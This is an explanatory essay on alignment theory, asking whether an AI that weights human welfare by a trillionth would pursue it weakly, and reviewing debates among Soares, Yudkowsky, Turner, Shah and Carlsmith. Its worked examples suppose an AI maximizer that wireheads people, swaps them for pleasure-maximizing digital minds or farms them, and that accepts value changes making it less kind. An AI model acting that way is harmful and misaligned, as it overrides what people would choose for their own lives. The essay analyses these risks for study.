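# Does a small weight on human welfare mean an AI would pursue it only weakly?

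## Caring a little and trying a little are different things

Researchers who study advanced AI often ask what would happen to people if a very powerful AI cared about them only slightly. Such an AI would have other aims that mattered far more to it, but all else equal, it would still prefer that humans do well rather than badly.

Suppose an AI controls the Sun's entire energy output and has some enormous project of its own. It gives human welfare a weight of one trillionth, so a full point of human welfare counts as much as a trillionth of a point of progress on the project. Even a trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, roughly twenty times the power humanity uses today. An AI that used that much power on people could greatly help or harm them.

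An AI that cares only slightly about human welfare could still try hard to promote it, so we can't assume it would leave people more or less as they are. "Cares slightly" can refer to three quantities that can vary separately. The weight is the exchange rate between human welfare and the AI's other aims. The budget is the share of its resources that the AI ends up using for people. Optimization strength is how hard the AI searches, within that budget, for whatever scores best by its own idea of welfare. None of these measures whether the result is good for people, which is what they would most want to know.

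In ordinary spending, too, how much of their income someone spends on a thing is separate from how hard they try to choose it well. Someone can spend one percent of their income on coffee and whole weekends looking for the best beans, while forty percent goes on rent for the first flat they viewed. Even after all that searching, the beans with the best reviews may taste horrible to them.

### The welfare term and its weight

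Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that a higher number means the agent prefers it. A person who awards flats points out of ten has a crude one. For the AI, write

U = A + wH

where A scores the project, H (the welfare term) scores how humans fare by the AI's own measure, and w is the weight, here 10⁻¹². In the flat-hunter's version, A might be points for low rent, H points for the view, and w a modest 0.05. Then even a perfect view makes up for only half a point of rent.

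The size of w means nothing until we fix the scales of A and H. If we double every number in H and halve w, the AI behaves exactly as before. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) faces a similar difficulty when it compares an AI's values with human ones. Its simplest model puts both on a scale from 0, the worst imaginable outcome, to 1, the best. If A and H are on such a scale, a weight of a trillionth specifies how much of A the AI would give up for a given gain in H.

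The weight alone also doesn't determine what share of its resources the AI spends on people. If the project's value A and human welfare H both rise in proportion to the resources spent on them, and at the same rate, then every joule adds more to U when spent on the project, so people get nothing. With the same weight, if both rise with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount, people get about a trillionth of the resources.

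The formula also assumes that U is additively separable, meaning that each term depends on its own part of the world and neither changes how the other scores. The two terms still compete for the same energy, even though they are separable in value. Somebody's wishes for a clean kitchen and for a cousin's good health are plausibly separable, but the values of two shoes in a pair are not, since a left shoe is worth very little without the right one. Human wishes about nature may well not be separable from other human wishes. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of conservation-minded people who, given the chance, would edit child-killing mosquitoes out of the nature they want to preserve.

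The argmax is the available option with the highest score. For the flat-hunter, it is the flat with the most points. Multiplying every flat's score by a trillionth doesn't change which flat that is.

### Measuring how hard an AI searches

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes measuring the strength of a search in bits. The method ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, then finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. This fraction is the chance that a random draw would have done as well. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal, so a fraction of 1/2 gives one bit and 1/1,024 gives ten.

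The best of N random options is therefore worth about log₂ N bits, since it usually lands around the top Nth of the range. Somebody who views eight flats and takes the best has applied about three bits of optimisation. *How to measure optimisation power* gives 19.9 bits for a solution as good as the best of a million random tries. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, instead measure pressure by the fraction of top-scoring options kept, where a smaller fraction means stronger pressure. Keeping the top one percent comes to 6.6 bits.

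The figure above needs a correction. Machine-learning researchers often measure optimization by KL divergence, which is roughly how far the distribution of chosen options has moved from the distribution of random ones. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that for the best of n draws this is at most ln n − (n−1)/n nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. For a million draws, the bound is 18.5 bits. The true value is close to the bound when there are so many options that the same one is hardly ever drawn twice. With few options, it can be much lower. If there are only two equally likely outcomes, the best of a million draws is worth at most one bit.

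So a figure in bits only makes sense relative to a set of options. For the AI in the example, the obvious set is everything it could do for, or to, humans with its budget. The budget determines which options are available, and optimization strength is how high the AI's choice ranks among them. A smaller budget leaves fewer options, though 380 terawatts would still leave a great many.

Random sampling is a way to measure optimization, but it is a slow way to optimize. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimates that it takes the best of around 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, or about 14 bits. Yudkowsky gives the example that one would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. A capable AI would not have to find its plans for humanity by random sampling, just as playwrights do not write by shuffling letters.

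None of these definitions includes w. Cross and colleagues also separate values from optimizing power in their mathematics. Their "optimizer" takes a value function, a starting probability for every state of the world, and a number k for optimizing power. When k = 0, the probabilities don't change. As k grows, they concentrate on the states with the highest value.

The scores and the optimization power, k, are separate inputs but can still interact, and the paper's two example optimizers respond differently to a tiny weight on human welfare. One puts all the probability on a single best state whenever k is above zero, so multiplying the scores by a trillionth changes nothing. The other, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kg), where g is the state's score, and then rescales. Only the product of k and g matters in this case, so multiplying g by a trillionth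 weakens the search exactly as much as multiplying k by a trillionth, and the AI would choose among its options for humanity almost at random. It is unclear which of the two, if either, a real AI would resemble.

Weak search is also called mild optimization. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an AI that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car pink and stops. The entry explains why giving an AI a small goal is not enough to produce this behavior. Suppose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting a car and walking away might succeed with probability 0.999, while a far more elaborate plan succeeds with probability 0.9999. An AI that maximizes expected utility picks the elaborate plan, and would convert every galaxy within reach into pink cars if that raised the probability to 0.99999.

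### Whether the result is good for people

H is the AI's measure of welfare, and it need not match what people would call living well. It may be a proxy, a measure that tracks its target in ordinary cases without being identical to it. Height is a proxy for skill at basketball, and a fair one for choosing between two strangers in a gym. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) uses Wadlow to illustrate extremal Goodhart, the failure in which a proxy stops tracking its target when pushed far outside the ordinary range. Another of its examples is the taste for sugar, which served people well only while sugar was scarce.

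When an AI pursues welfare, the extreme outcome that writers worry about most is wireheading, which means producing the signal of welfare, such as constant pleasure, without the life it normally accompanies. A drug that gives someone the feeling of achievement when they have achieved nothing does this on a small scale. An AI whose H counted only pleasure might do it to everyone, because the result would score very high on H.

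The relation between strength and outcome is easy to compute in a toy case from Cross and colleagues. Two trains approach a junction, and an AI controls a switch for each. If both trains go straight, all is well. If one turns, it loses time. If both turn, they crash. The AI's values agree with human values about three of the four switch settings but are badly wrong about the setting where both trains turn.

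| Setting | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A setting chosen at random has an average human value of 0.5. Choosing at random from the AI's top two settings, which is one bit of optimization, lowers the average to 0.45. Choosing the AI's top-ranked setting, which is two bits, makes the trains crash. An AI that ranked the settings by the human column would use the same two bits to send both trains straight through. So the number of bits alone does not determine whether a strong search is good or bad for the passengers. Neither does the weight, because dividing every value in the AI's column by a trillion still leaves the crash ranked first.

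The case is a bit contrived, since the single error falls on the worst possible setting, but it shows that "a small weight on human welfare" is ambiguous. The If Anyone Builds It page contrasts an AI that has the full set of human values but gives them little weight with one whose values are only partly humanlike. In the formula, both could have w = 10⁻¹² and differ only in H.

### Where the question arose

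The dispute goes back to 2023, when Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that an AI might well have some tiny amount of kindness toward humans. Christiano measured kindness informally by the fraction of its resources that an agent would give to helping weaker agents get what they want (the budget, in the terms used above), and also by how highly the agent weighs that preference against its others (the weight). Soares preferred the word "pseudokindness" for caring, in some sense, about satisfying the preferences of existing weaker agents.

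Christiano measured an AI's kindness by the fraction of its resources it would devote to humans. That suits his question, which was whether an AI would care so little that it killed everyone for their atoms, but it doesn't cover how the AI would use those resources. Suppose two AIs each devote a trillionth of their resources to giving humans what they want, which makes them equally kind by his measure. One supplies land, energy and medicine, and otherwise lets people get on with their lives. The other searches everything it could do with its trillionth for the arrangement that best satisfies its formula for what humans want, and settles on something no human would have agreed to.

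There are roughly four positions on what a very small weight would mean in practice. On one view, the weight determines only how many resources the AI devotes to human welfare, and the AI then looks for the outcome that scores highest on its measure of human welfare within that limit. Another is that minds need not maximize their values at all, so a slight concern for people could influence an AI's decisions without making it search for extremes. A more hopeful view is that even a trillionth of the AI's resources could serve people well if the AI used them to pursue human welfare strongly. Others doubt that the small concern would stay separate from the AI's larger aims, and expect those aims to reshape it.

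Some of these views are compatible. Someone could think both that the weight sets only the budget and that people would fare well as a result. The disagreement is mostly about whether effort falls with weight, and how badly people fare when an AI pushes a slightly wrong H to its extreme.

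## The view that weight sets the budget and not the search

If the weight sets only the budget, an AI that gives human welfare a weight of one trillionth will use that budget exactly as an AI that cared only about human welfare would.

Multiplying every option's score on H by the same positive number w doesn't change which options score highest. If H(x*) ≥ H(x) for every available option x, then wH(x*) ≥ wH(x), because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number preserves it. Dividing by w reverses the step, so no new options join the highest-scoring set. Osborne proves more generally, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, that applying any increasing function to the scores leaves this set unchanged.

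The result also holds when the AI is unsure what its options will lead to. It then compares average scores, and multiplying every score by w multiplies every average by w too. (This isn't true of every increasing function. Taking logarithms of the scores can make a safe option overtake a risky one.)

The view holds for any positive weight w on human welfare, however small, but not for zero. An AI with w = 10⁻¹² has a complete ranking of the ways it could treat people, and it is the same ranking it would have with w = 1. If w were zero, the AI would have no reason to prefer any of them.

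This doesn't settle the matter, because the AI maximizes A + wH, not just wH. Changing w changes which overall plan is best. With a large enough weight, the AI might give up its project and spend everything on people. So we need to separate the part of the choice that depends on w from the part that doesn't.

### Splitting the choice in two

Let R be all the AI's resources and b the budget it spends on people. Call any particular arrangement for people a design. Once the AI has fixed b, the project gets R − b, and the project's score is the same whichever design the AI picks. The best design is therefore whichever one has the highest H among those that cost b or less. Write h(b) for that highest score. The AI then only has to choose the b that maximizes

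A(R − b) + w h(b)

The weight appears in this budget decision, but it doesn't appear in the design decision at all.

Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gives a household example. Sarah works out the best wardrobe she could buy with each possible clothes budget. She then decides how much of her income to spend on clothes, based on how much she would enjoy each wardrobe. If she cared less about clothes, she would spend less on them, but she would still choose the same wardrobe for any given budget.

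Economists studied this way of choosing in the 1950s as a theory of consumer spending. Strotz (1957), in *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree*, considered a consumer whose utility function has branches, such as food and clothing, each with its own score. Such a consumer can divide their income among the branches, then shop for each branch independently. Gorman (1959), in *Separable Utility and Aggregation*, worked out when the consumer can set the branch budgets knowing only an overall price for each branch, such as the price of food in general.

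Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975) explain in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* that the two decisions have different conditions. Shopping independently within each branch works if and only if preferences are weakly separable, meaning that the consumer's ranking of options within a branch doesn't depend on what they have bought elsewhere. A consumer who knows every price can divide income among the branches without any separability, but one who knows only an overall price for each branch can do so only under further conditions. Given weak separability, it is enough for every branch to be homothetic, which means that a bigger budget buys more of the same mix. Gorman's theorem allows one alternative, an additive utility function with a particular restriction on each branch.

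Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1970) built a step-by-step procedure for setting the budgets and showed that it is consistent only if utility separates into homothetic parts. Gorman had assumed more than two branches, but the AI here has only two, A and H. Blackorby and Russell extended Gorman's theorem to two branches in 1997.

A capable AI presumably wouldn't need to set its budgets from overall prices, because it could work out h(b) directly. Weak separability would then be enough, so U wouldn't have to be a sum. If U were A multiplied by H, with both positive, the AI would still pick the design with the highest H once it had fixed the project's share.

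Homotheticity also matters because, without it, the weight can affect the design through the budget. For example, a design that needs a huge factory to produce even the first unit might be the best use of a large budget but impossible with a small one. The strict claim is therefore that w affects the design only through b. Two AIs with the same H and the same b will pick designs that are equally good by that H, whatever their weights.

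The weight alone doesn't set the budget either. Suppose the project can use only half of the AI's resources, and any more would add nothing to A. An AI with w = 10⁻¹² would then spend the whole other half on people, as long as more spending kept raising H. However, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if training gives an AI a utility function with a hundred uncontrolled pieces, at least one of them will probably always benefit from a little more energy. If that is right, some other aim always competes with H for resources, and a small weight does usually mean a small budget.

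### A worked example

Suppose the project's score is simply the share of resources that it receives, and that welfare has diminishing returns. The AI maximizes

U = (R − b)/R + w ln(1 + S/s)

where S is the total welfare score that the budget buys and s sets how soon the returns diminish. The welfare term H is the whole logarithm. It rises whenever S rises, so by Osborne's result the design with the highest S also has the highest H.

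Let R be 10²² units and s be 10⁶. If the AI's resources are the Sun's entire output, one unit is about 38 kilowatts, roughly fifteen times what the average person uses today. First suppose each unit spent on people yields one point of S, so that S = b.

Moving one more unit from the project to people costs the project 1/R. It adds w/(s + b) to the welfare side, which shrinks as b grows. The AI keeps moving units until the gain no longer covers the cost, and that happens when

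b = wR − s

A weight of 10⁻³ gives a budget of about 10¹⁹ units. A weight of 10⁻¹² gives about 10¹⁰ units, or 380 terawatts, a trillionth of the Sun's output. Below 10⁻¹⁶, the formula gives a negative number, and the AI spends nothing on human welfare because even the first unit is worth more to the project.

(H here isn't on a scale from 0 to 1. It would reach about 37 if the AI spent everything on people at this rate. Putting it on a 0-to-1 scale would multiply each weight by 37, which makes little difference when the weights range over many powers of ten.)

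Now suppose the AI can choose between two designs. The first is people living much as they do now, each of whom uses one unit and scores one point. The second is digital minds, which run on computers and feel constant pleasure. Each uses a thousandth of a unit, or 38 watts, and scores two points, because this AI's H measures little besides pleasure. A unit therefore yields 2,000 points when used for digital minds, compared with one point when used for people.

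Digital minds therefore score 2,000 times as much at any budget. The AI never buys a mixture, because moving any unit from digital minds to people would lower S. The table shows what it would buy at four weights.

| Weight | If only present-day people are on offer | If both designs are on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | about 10¹⁹ people | about 10²² digital minds |
| 10⁻¹² | about 10¹⁰ people | about 10¹³ digital minds |
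| 10⁻¹⁷ | nothing | about 100 million digital minds |
| 10⁻²⁰ | nothing | nothing |

At a weight of 10⁻¹⁷, an AI would do nothing for ordinary people, but digital minds yield so many points per unit that it would still create some. In general, a design that yields q points per unit gives a budget of wR − s/q, so the AI will act on a smaller weight if a more efficient design is available. With digital minds, it will act on weights down to 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

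The scores and costs are invented, but the outcome doesn't depend much on them. If each digital mind scored only a hundredth as much as a person, a unit spent on digital minds would still yield ten points, and the AI would still choose them. It would choose present-day people only if no other design yielded more points per unit.

The outcome depends much more on the form of H. Suppose H were the sum of two logarithms, one for the score from people and one for the score from digital minds. Each kind would then have its own diminishing returns, and the AI would spend wR − s on people and wR − 500 on digital minds. With the same weight of 10⁻¹² and an equally thorough search, about ten billion people would live as they do now alongside the digital minds.

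### When only existing people count

In the example, the AI passes over today's people because creating new minds raises H. If H counted only people who already exist, digital minds created from scratch would add nothing to it, and the AI would have about eight billion people to provide for. At one unit each, they would need eight billion units, which is within the budget of ten billion that a weight of 10⁻¹² allows. Everyone would get their 38 kilowatts, and the other two billion units would go back to the project.

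The outcome is less secure than it looks, because the AI can also change how existing people live. If H counts a digital copy of someone as that same person, the AI could copy all eight billion people and give the copies constant pleasure. This would score twice as high and use eight million units instead of eight billion.

If H requires a living body, the AI could put people's bodies somewhere small and keep them in constant pleasure with drugs. According to Yudkowsky's essay, a human body runs on 100 watts. That makes 800 gigawatts for everyone, or about a five-hundredth of the 380 terawatts. Even if care and drugs brought the resources used to a hundredth of a unit per person, this would take far less than present-day lives do and score twice as high under this H.

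So counting only existing people prevents the AI from replacing them with other minds, but not from wireheading them. To prevent wireheading, H would have to give a drugged life a low score, perhaps by making the score depend on whether the person would have agreed to it.

A smaller weight makes it harder to avoid the designs that use few resources. At a weight of 10⁻¹³, the budget is about a billion units. If present-day lives were the only design, the AI would provide for about one person in eight and do nothing for the rest. If the drugged lives were also available, it could give everyone one of those using 80 million units.

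An AI that maximizes expected utility has reason to keep working on welfare even after its welfare score reaches the maximum, because it can always try to make success more certain, as Arbital's example of the pink car shows. Suppose it has made its eight billion digital copies and is 99.9 percent sure that they will last. At a weight of 10⁻¹², it would give up as much as about 87 million units to become 99.99 percent sure, which is more than ten times what it gives up to run them.

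### Who argues in this spirit

The two-stage split and the worked example are a reconstruction. They don't come from the people who have written most about AIs that care slightly about human welfare, though several of the ideas in them have well-known sources.

The idea that some other design would beat present-day people comes from Soares and Yudkowsky. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It*, addresses the hope that an AI would keep people around because they served some other goal it had. The page's main example is an AI that loves symmetry, which might seem to have a reason to preserve humans because their bodies are fairly symmetrical.

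Soares and Yudkowsky reply that the AI could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something more symmetrical. Even if its idea of symmetry somehow required humans, today's humans would not be the most symmetrical possible, so it could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer better ones. And even if it kept ordinary humans, letting them run around free would not be the most efficient way to keep them alive, so they would probably end up in something like farms.

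Soares and Yudkowsky support the last two of these points with what people have done to chickens. We have no more efficient way to make eggs than to have hens lay them, and factory farms keep hens in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers have also bred hens that lay faster, and some meat chickens now grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Soares and Yudkowsky add that people may stop raising cows even for beef, since several companies are trying to make it without them.

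This argument concerns goals that are not about people. Soares and Yudkowsky explicitly set aside an AI that cares about human welfare for its own sake, and they don't extend the argument to a flawed H on that page. Extending it looks reasonable to the extent that H, like the symmetry goal, scores arrangements of matter and doesn't have to give the highest score to free and healthy people.

But H, unlike the symmetry goal, is at least an attempt to measure welfare. If feelings are part of even a crude measure, an AI that maximizes it can't ignore how people feel the way a farm that maximizes eggs can ignore how its hens feel. So we can't infer from the chickens alone that people would suffer. The example still supports a narrower point, that the way to score well with the fewest resources is rarely how the subjects would have chosen to live.

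Elsewhere on the If Anyone Builds It site, Soares and Yudkowsky consider a case closer to a small weight, in which an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". Their best guess is that even this would go badly, partly because the phrase can be interpreted in so many ways. The AI might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might decide that it can't spare much matter for humans, digitize their brains, and leave them in a simulation where the first person to master it becomes a permanent dictator.

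They offer these as examples, not predictions. The nematode case is like the digital minds case, because in both the AI finds something that counts under its measure and that it can supply in bulk. In the digitized brains case, the AI moves people out of their bodies because the budget is small.

Yudkowsky's figures for sunlight allow a similar calculation for the Earth. Our planet catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap so that light could still reach us, the gap would cost about 450 times the whole budget that a weight of 10⁻¹² earns. By the formula in the worked example, the AI would need a weight of at least 5 × 10⁻¹¹ before it preferred a sunlit Earth with eight billion people on it to doing nothing for them. With a trillionth, it could keep everybody alive many times over, but not on the planet as it is now. (Yudkowsky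 uses the sunlight figure to make a different point, that an AI with no concern for people wouldn't give up even a tiny share of its income for them.)

The reconstruction also borrows the idea that a superintelligence would search hard for whatever scores highest on its measure. Carlsmith finds this assumption throughout Yudkowsky's work, which usually depicts a future that some agent optimizes to an extreme. In the standard story about AI risk, the AI needs no special zeal for this, because any mind that capable would optimize intensely for whatever it values. If so, the AI would sacrifice less of its other aims for a weak preference than for a strong one, but it would pursue both with its full intelligence.

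Yudkowsky illustrates the standard story with the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn although it has nothing like human passion. It does this because it runs a general search for moves that lead to a win. One could build a version that gives pawns away when it is certain to win anyway, but it would be no simpler. The analogy supports the claim that a powerful search doesn't neglect small things by default. It gives weaker support to the claim about small weights, because a pawn is useful to Stockfish only as a means to winning, its only goal. For an AI with a trillionth of its concern on people, human welfare is a separate goal that contributes almost nothing to the main one.

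Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument that hard search and a slightly wrong measure combine badly. He doesn't think it amounts to a proof, and says we need to know much more about when and why the measure stops tracking what people want. He also points out that a fair number of humans would endorse some of the outcomes Yudkowsky treats as disasters, such as people having ideal experiences inside machines. Those humans might not consider the digital minds in the example a failure, or at least wouldn't object to their constant pleasure.

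### What the view assumes

The proof about scaling applies only to a maximizer, an agent that always picks the option with the highest score. A Boltzmann optimizer, for instance, could choose between people and digital minds almost at random, and other agents might not maximize anything.

The AI must also have to give up very little to search. Switching from people to digital minds adds about 7.6 to H at any weight well above 10⁻¹⁶, but at a weight of a trillionth, this adds only about 7.6 trillionths to U. The AI in the example makes the switch because it gives up nothing to find the better design.

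The view also needs preferences to be separable, and everyday preferences often aren't. Bergstrom describes a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of gasoline, and a bicycle to a car if she has none. She can't rank the vehicles without knowing how much gasoline she has. Similarly, if an AI's project affected how it wanted people to be, it could not choose a design for them by H alone.

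Even if an AI's values are separable, its choices for one goal can limit its options for another. Bergstrom's definition assumes that what someone can choose within one group of goods doesn't depend on what they choose in the other. But if the project required taking the Earth apart, the AI couldn't leave people on it, however large their budget.

Finally, the bad outcomes in the example occur only if H is flawed. Suppose H gave a present-day life 3,000 points instead of one, with everything else unchanged. A unit of the budget would then add more points if used for people than for digital minds, so the AI would use its whole budget for people at any weight high enough to achieve anything. At a weight of a trillionth, it would have about 380 terawatts to use for them, and it would search just as hard for the best way to do so.

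## The view that values need not be maximized at all

The proof about scaling assumes an agent that picks whichever option scores highest. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that minds with values don't generally work that way, and that human minds certainly don't. If Turner is right, an AI could care slightly about people without having anything like an H that it tries to maximize.

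Turner calls a value a "shard", an influence on decisions that certain situations activate. Someone who values doing well at school, for example, has a shard that makes them more likely, in a range of situations, to choose what leads to learning and good grades.

In his most detailed example, a person's love of candy consists of a few thousand small rules that a lifetime of rewards has built up. One rule makes them grab candy when they see it. Another makes them plan how to get some when they are hungry, low on sugar and think they could find it. A third makes their mouth water if they hear the word while fairly hungry. If we deleted the third rule, they would still love candy in the ordinary way and wouldn't start pursuing a distorted substitute for it. But replacing "candy" with "flower" in every rule would do real damage, because they would then eat flowers when hungry.

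On this account, maximizing a love of candy doesn't mean much. Rules like these need not rank outcomes, let alone assign them numbers. We could look for whatever activates the rules most strongly, but Turner expects that we would find some bizarre stimulus rather than a life with lots of candy.

The formula U = A + wH therefore has no obvious counterpart in such a mind. A weak value might be one that few situations activate, or one that is often active but usually overridden by other values. Turner's account provides no way to calculate a share of the Sun's output from either kind of weakness.

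In Turner's account, a shard can draw on everything the mind knows and all its ability to plan, so it may change the world a great deal. He claims that when a person values candy, this planning aims at candy rather than at a high reading on the person's own candy detector.

### Two kinds of child

Turner explains the difference with a mother whose child has been goofing off at school. She could turn the child into what he calls value-child, who cares about working hard and behaving well, or evaluation-child, who cares only about choosing plans that the mother would rate highly for hard work and good behavior.

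At first, the two behave alike. Evaluation-child, though, chooses plans by consulting a model of his mother. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model rates plans that involve the gym teacher slightly too highly. He starts spending more time near the gym teacher and less on his work. As he gets smarter, he finds bigger errors in the model. Perhaps it returns ten million, instead of the usual eight or nine, if he tilts his head at 63 degrees and draws certain scribbles on a blackboard.

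Value-child has no reason to draw the scribbles, because drawing them isn't working hard. In Turner's story of the child's first day at school, his friends start discussing the video game Fortnite, and he predicts that if he stays, he will daydream through math. So he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts walking away. He compared plans and picked one in order to learn some math, not to have a plan that he rates highly.

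Turner does not object to evaluating plans. Someone who thinks of five things to do with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun would be like evaluation-child only if their sole goal in life were to find the plan they would rate as the most fun.

### Why searching every plan is self-defeating

Turner also objects to argmax when the options are all the plans an agent could carry out. Any way of scoring plans has errors, so an agent that picks the top-scoring plan tends to pick one it has overrated. This is the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. With few options it does little harm. If Turner is choosing among three research directions and is grumpy when he thinks about one of them, he may pick the wrong one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

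A list of every possible plan also contains the plans that mislead the scorer most. Suppose a group of people spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce, and then write down a number. Turner expects at least one plan to damage their minds and make them write down an enormous number, and argmax would choose that plan. He expects the same problem with goals as simple as planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe, so he doesn't attribute it to the complexity of human values.

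An agent that wants diamonds therefore has a reason not to search this way. It would spend effort finding plans that fool it, and more effort trying not to fall for them. If it can think about its own thinking, it can predict that imagining a superintelligence built to deceive it won't lead to more diamonds, and think about better ways to make diamonds instead.

Turner has sketched such an agent in code. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, and adopts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't think of any improvement. Unlike the formal rules for mild choice, the sketch sets no point at which the agent has done enough, so any protection it offers must come from the kinds of changes the agent thinks of.

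### What this means for a slight kindness

In the 2023 thread on Soares's essay, a commenter who uses Turner's vocabulary applied the idea to kindness. The commenter doubted that an AI with a tendency to respect weaker agents' preferences would favor the plans that score highest on its own measure of respect. The commenter added that a nice person isn't "being maximally nice" and doesn't wish to be.

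This view fits how most nice people behave. Someone who is slightly kind to their neighbors takes in their parcels and keeps the noise down, but doesn't try to maximize their welfare. An AI with this kind of kindness might leave people their land and sunlight because it noticed they needed them, and it might never consider making digital minds that feel constant pleasure.

But the argument would also hold if the kindness were strong. A parent who would do anything for their child doesn't look for the stimulus that would most strongly trigger their parental feelings, either. So Turner's view agrees with the budget view that a value's weight doesn't determine how it guides the search, but disagrees about whether any value, strong or weak, makes a mind look for the highest score.

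Stronger values can also undermine a weak one through ordinary motivated reasoning. Turner grants that one value can distort an agent's judgment about what serves another. For example, someone who likes luxury might justify buying a golden laptop by reasoning that the purchase stimulates the economy and so helps people. An AI that gave people only a trillionth of its concern would have plenty of motivation to conclude that whatever suited its project was also kind. Turner thinks the problem should disappear once an agent is smart enough to strike a bargain among its values.

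### When the value itself is slightly wrong

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Turner that a capable AI's plans must be strongly selected for something, however it comes up with them. Considering only two or three plans doesn't make the AI safe, because something made it think of those plans rather than others.

Shah asked why the mother would get value-child and not "almost-value-child", who values challenges that take hard work. This child signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He does this because he cares about something slightly different from what she had in mind, not because he has fooled himself about anything.

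Turner answered that values don't need to be perfect: one student may care a bit more about grades and another about learning, and both will probably do well. Shah agreed that losing a rule or two does no harm, but he worried that if training sometimes rewarded an AI for making pretty, transparent rocks, the AI might eventually fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner himself says that shards optimize the world hard, so a wrong shard would optimize hard for the wrong thing.

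Shah's argument seems stronger here, at least for an AI that is only slightly kind. The AI in the earlier example chose digital minds because it cared about little besides pleasure, not because it misjudged them. Turner gives a good reason to think that an AI that cares about people living well wouldn't look for things that merely fool it into thinking they are. But he doesn't show that a slightly kind AI would care about people living well rather than about something that usually goes with it.

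Another critic doubts that the tolerance for missing rules comes from having no score. An evaluator could compare each plan with a billion known patterns and average their grades, and it too would still work if a few patterns were missing. If that is right, the tolerance comes from having many overlapping ways to recognize a good life, and an H could have those as well.

In Shah's other example, an AI that really values diamonds already runs fleets of diamond factories. It discovers a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities. At that scale, even a 0.001 percent gain in efficiency is worth a lot, so the AI has to work out how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. Shah thinks one could describe this as a search for errors in the AI's concept of a diamond, much like the search Turner objects to.

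Turner replied that the AI might come across such an error but would want to avoid it, whereas evaluation-child looks for errors. A commenter who agreed with Turner added that the AI might accept 99.9 percent purity only after finding a way to commit itself never to go lower. Shah asked what would count as an error. Evaluation-child makes no error by his own standard when he draws the scribbles. He does make one by human standards, but so does an AI with slightly wrong values, and that AI has no wish to correct itself.

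For people, the equivalent of an impure diamond might be a digital copy of someone or a body that drugs keep happy. An AI with few resources to spend on human welfare would have more reason to accept such substitutes.

### The argument about diamonds

Diamonds come up often in this debate because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute once posed the problem of designing an AI that would definitely maximize the amount of diamond, even if the design needed impossible amounts of computing power. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how one might train an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. The AI would do tasks such as walking to a diamond, winning simulated chess games and solving real-world mazes. After each task, it would get to be near a diamond and receive a reward. Turner later added a note that he was not trying to build a diamond maximizer, which he thinks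 would be extremely hard.

Soares objected in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that training only about diamonds wouldn't teach the AI to think, and that training that did would also give it other goals, such as understanding the world. It might also come to care about glitter, or about being near diamonds. Once it was smart enough to reflect, it would have to settle the conflicts among these goals, and Soares saw no reason to expect diamonds to win. He compared the AI to a person who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels quietly uneasy about it. We can't tell which feeling will survive reflection from which one is louder now.

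In the comments on Soares's post, Turner replied that the diamond could come at the end of any task that takes skill, so the training could demand as much thinking as needed. He said the AI might care about glitter in addition to diamonds, not instead of them. When reflecting on its values, an AI that chooses mainly by what leads to more diamonds would reject any change that it expected to lead to fewer. Turner agreed that the value might never form properly, and he considers this one of the main ways the plan could fail.

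In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, Soares also complained that people keep answering the diamond problem with training that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. He thinks this sheds little light on how to build a mind that cleanly pursues one objective. That may be a fair criticism of a research proposal, but the question here is about an AI that cares a little about people in some contexts.

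Soares's doubt about reflection does apply to such an AI, and Turner's answer doesn't transfer well because Turner assumes that the AI decides mainly on the basis of diamonds. An AI with a trillionth of its concern on people would judge changes to its own values almost entirely by how they affected its project. It would probably accept a change that made it slightly better at the project and slightly less kind.

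### Kindness as a rule about actions

People who expect powerful AIs to be maximizers often rely on coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. They will pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with and less money. Agents whose choices fit a consistent utility function avoid such losses, so these people expect that a powerful AI would come to have one.

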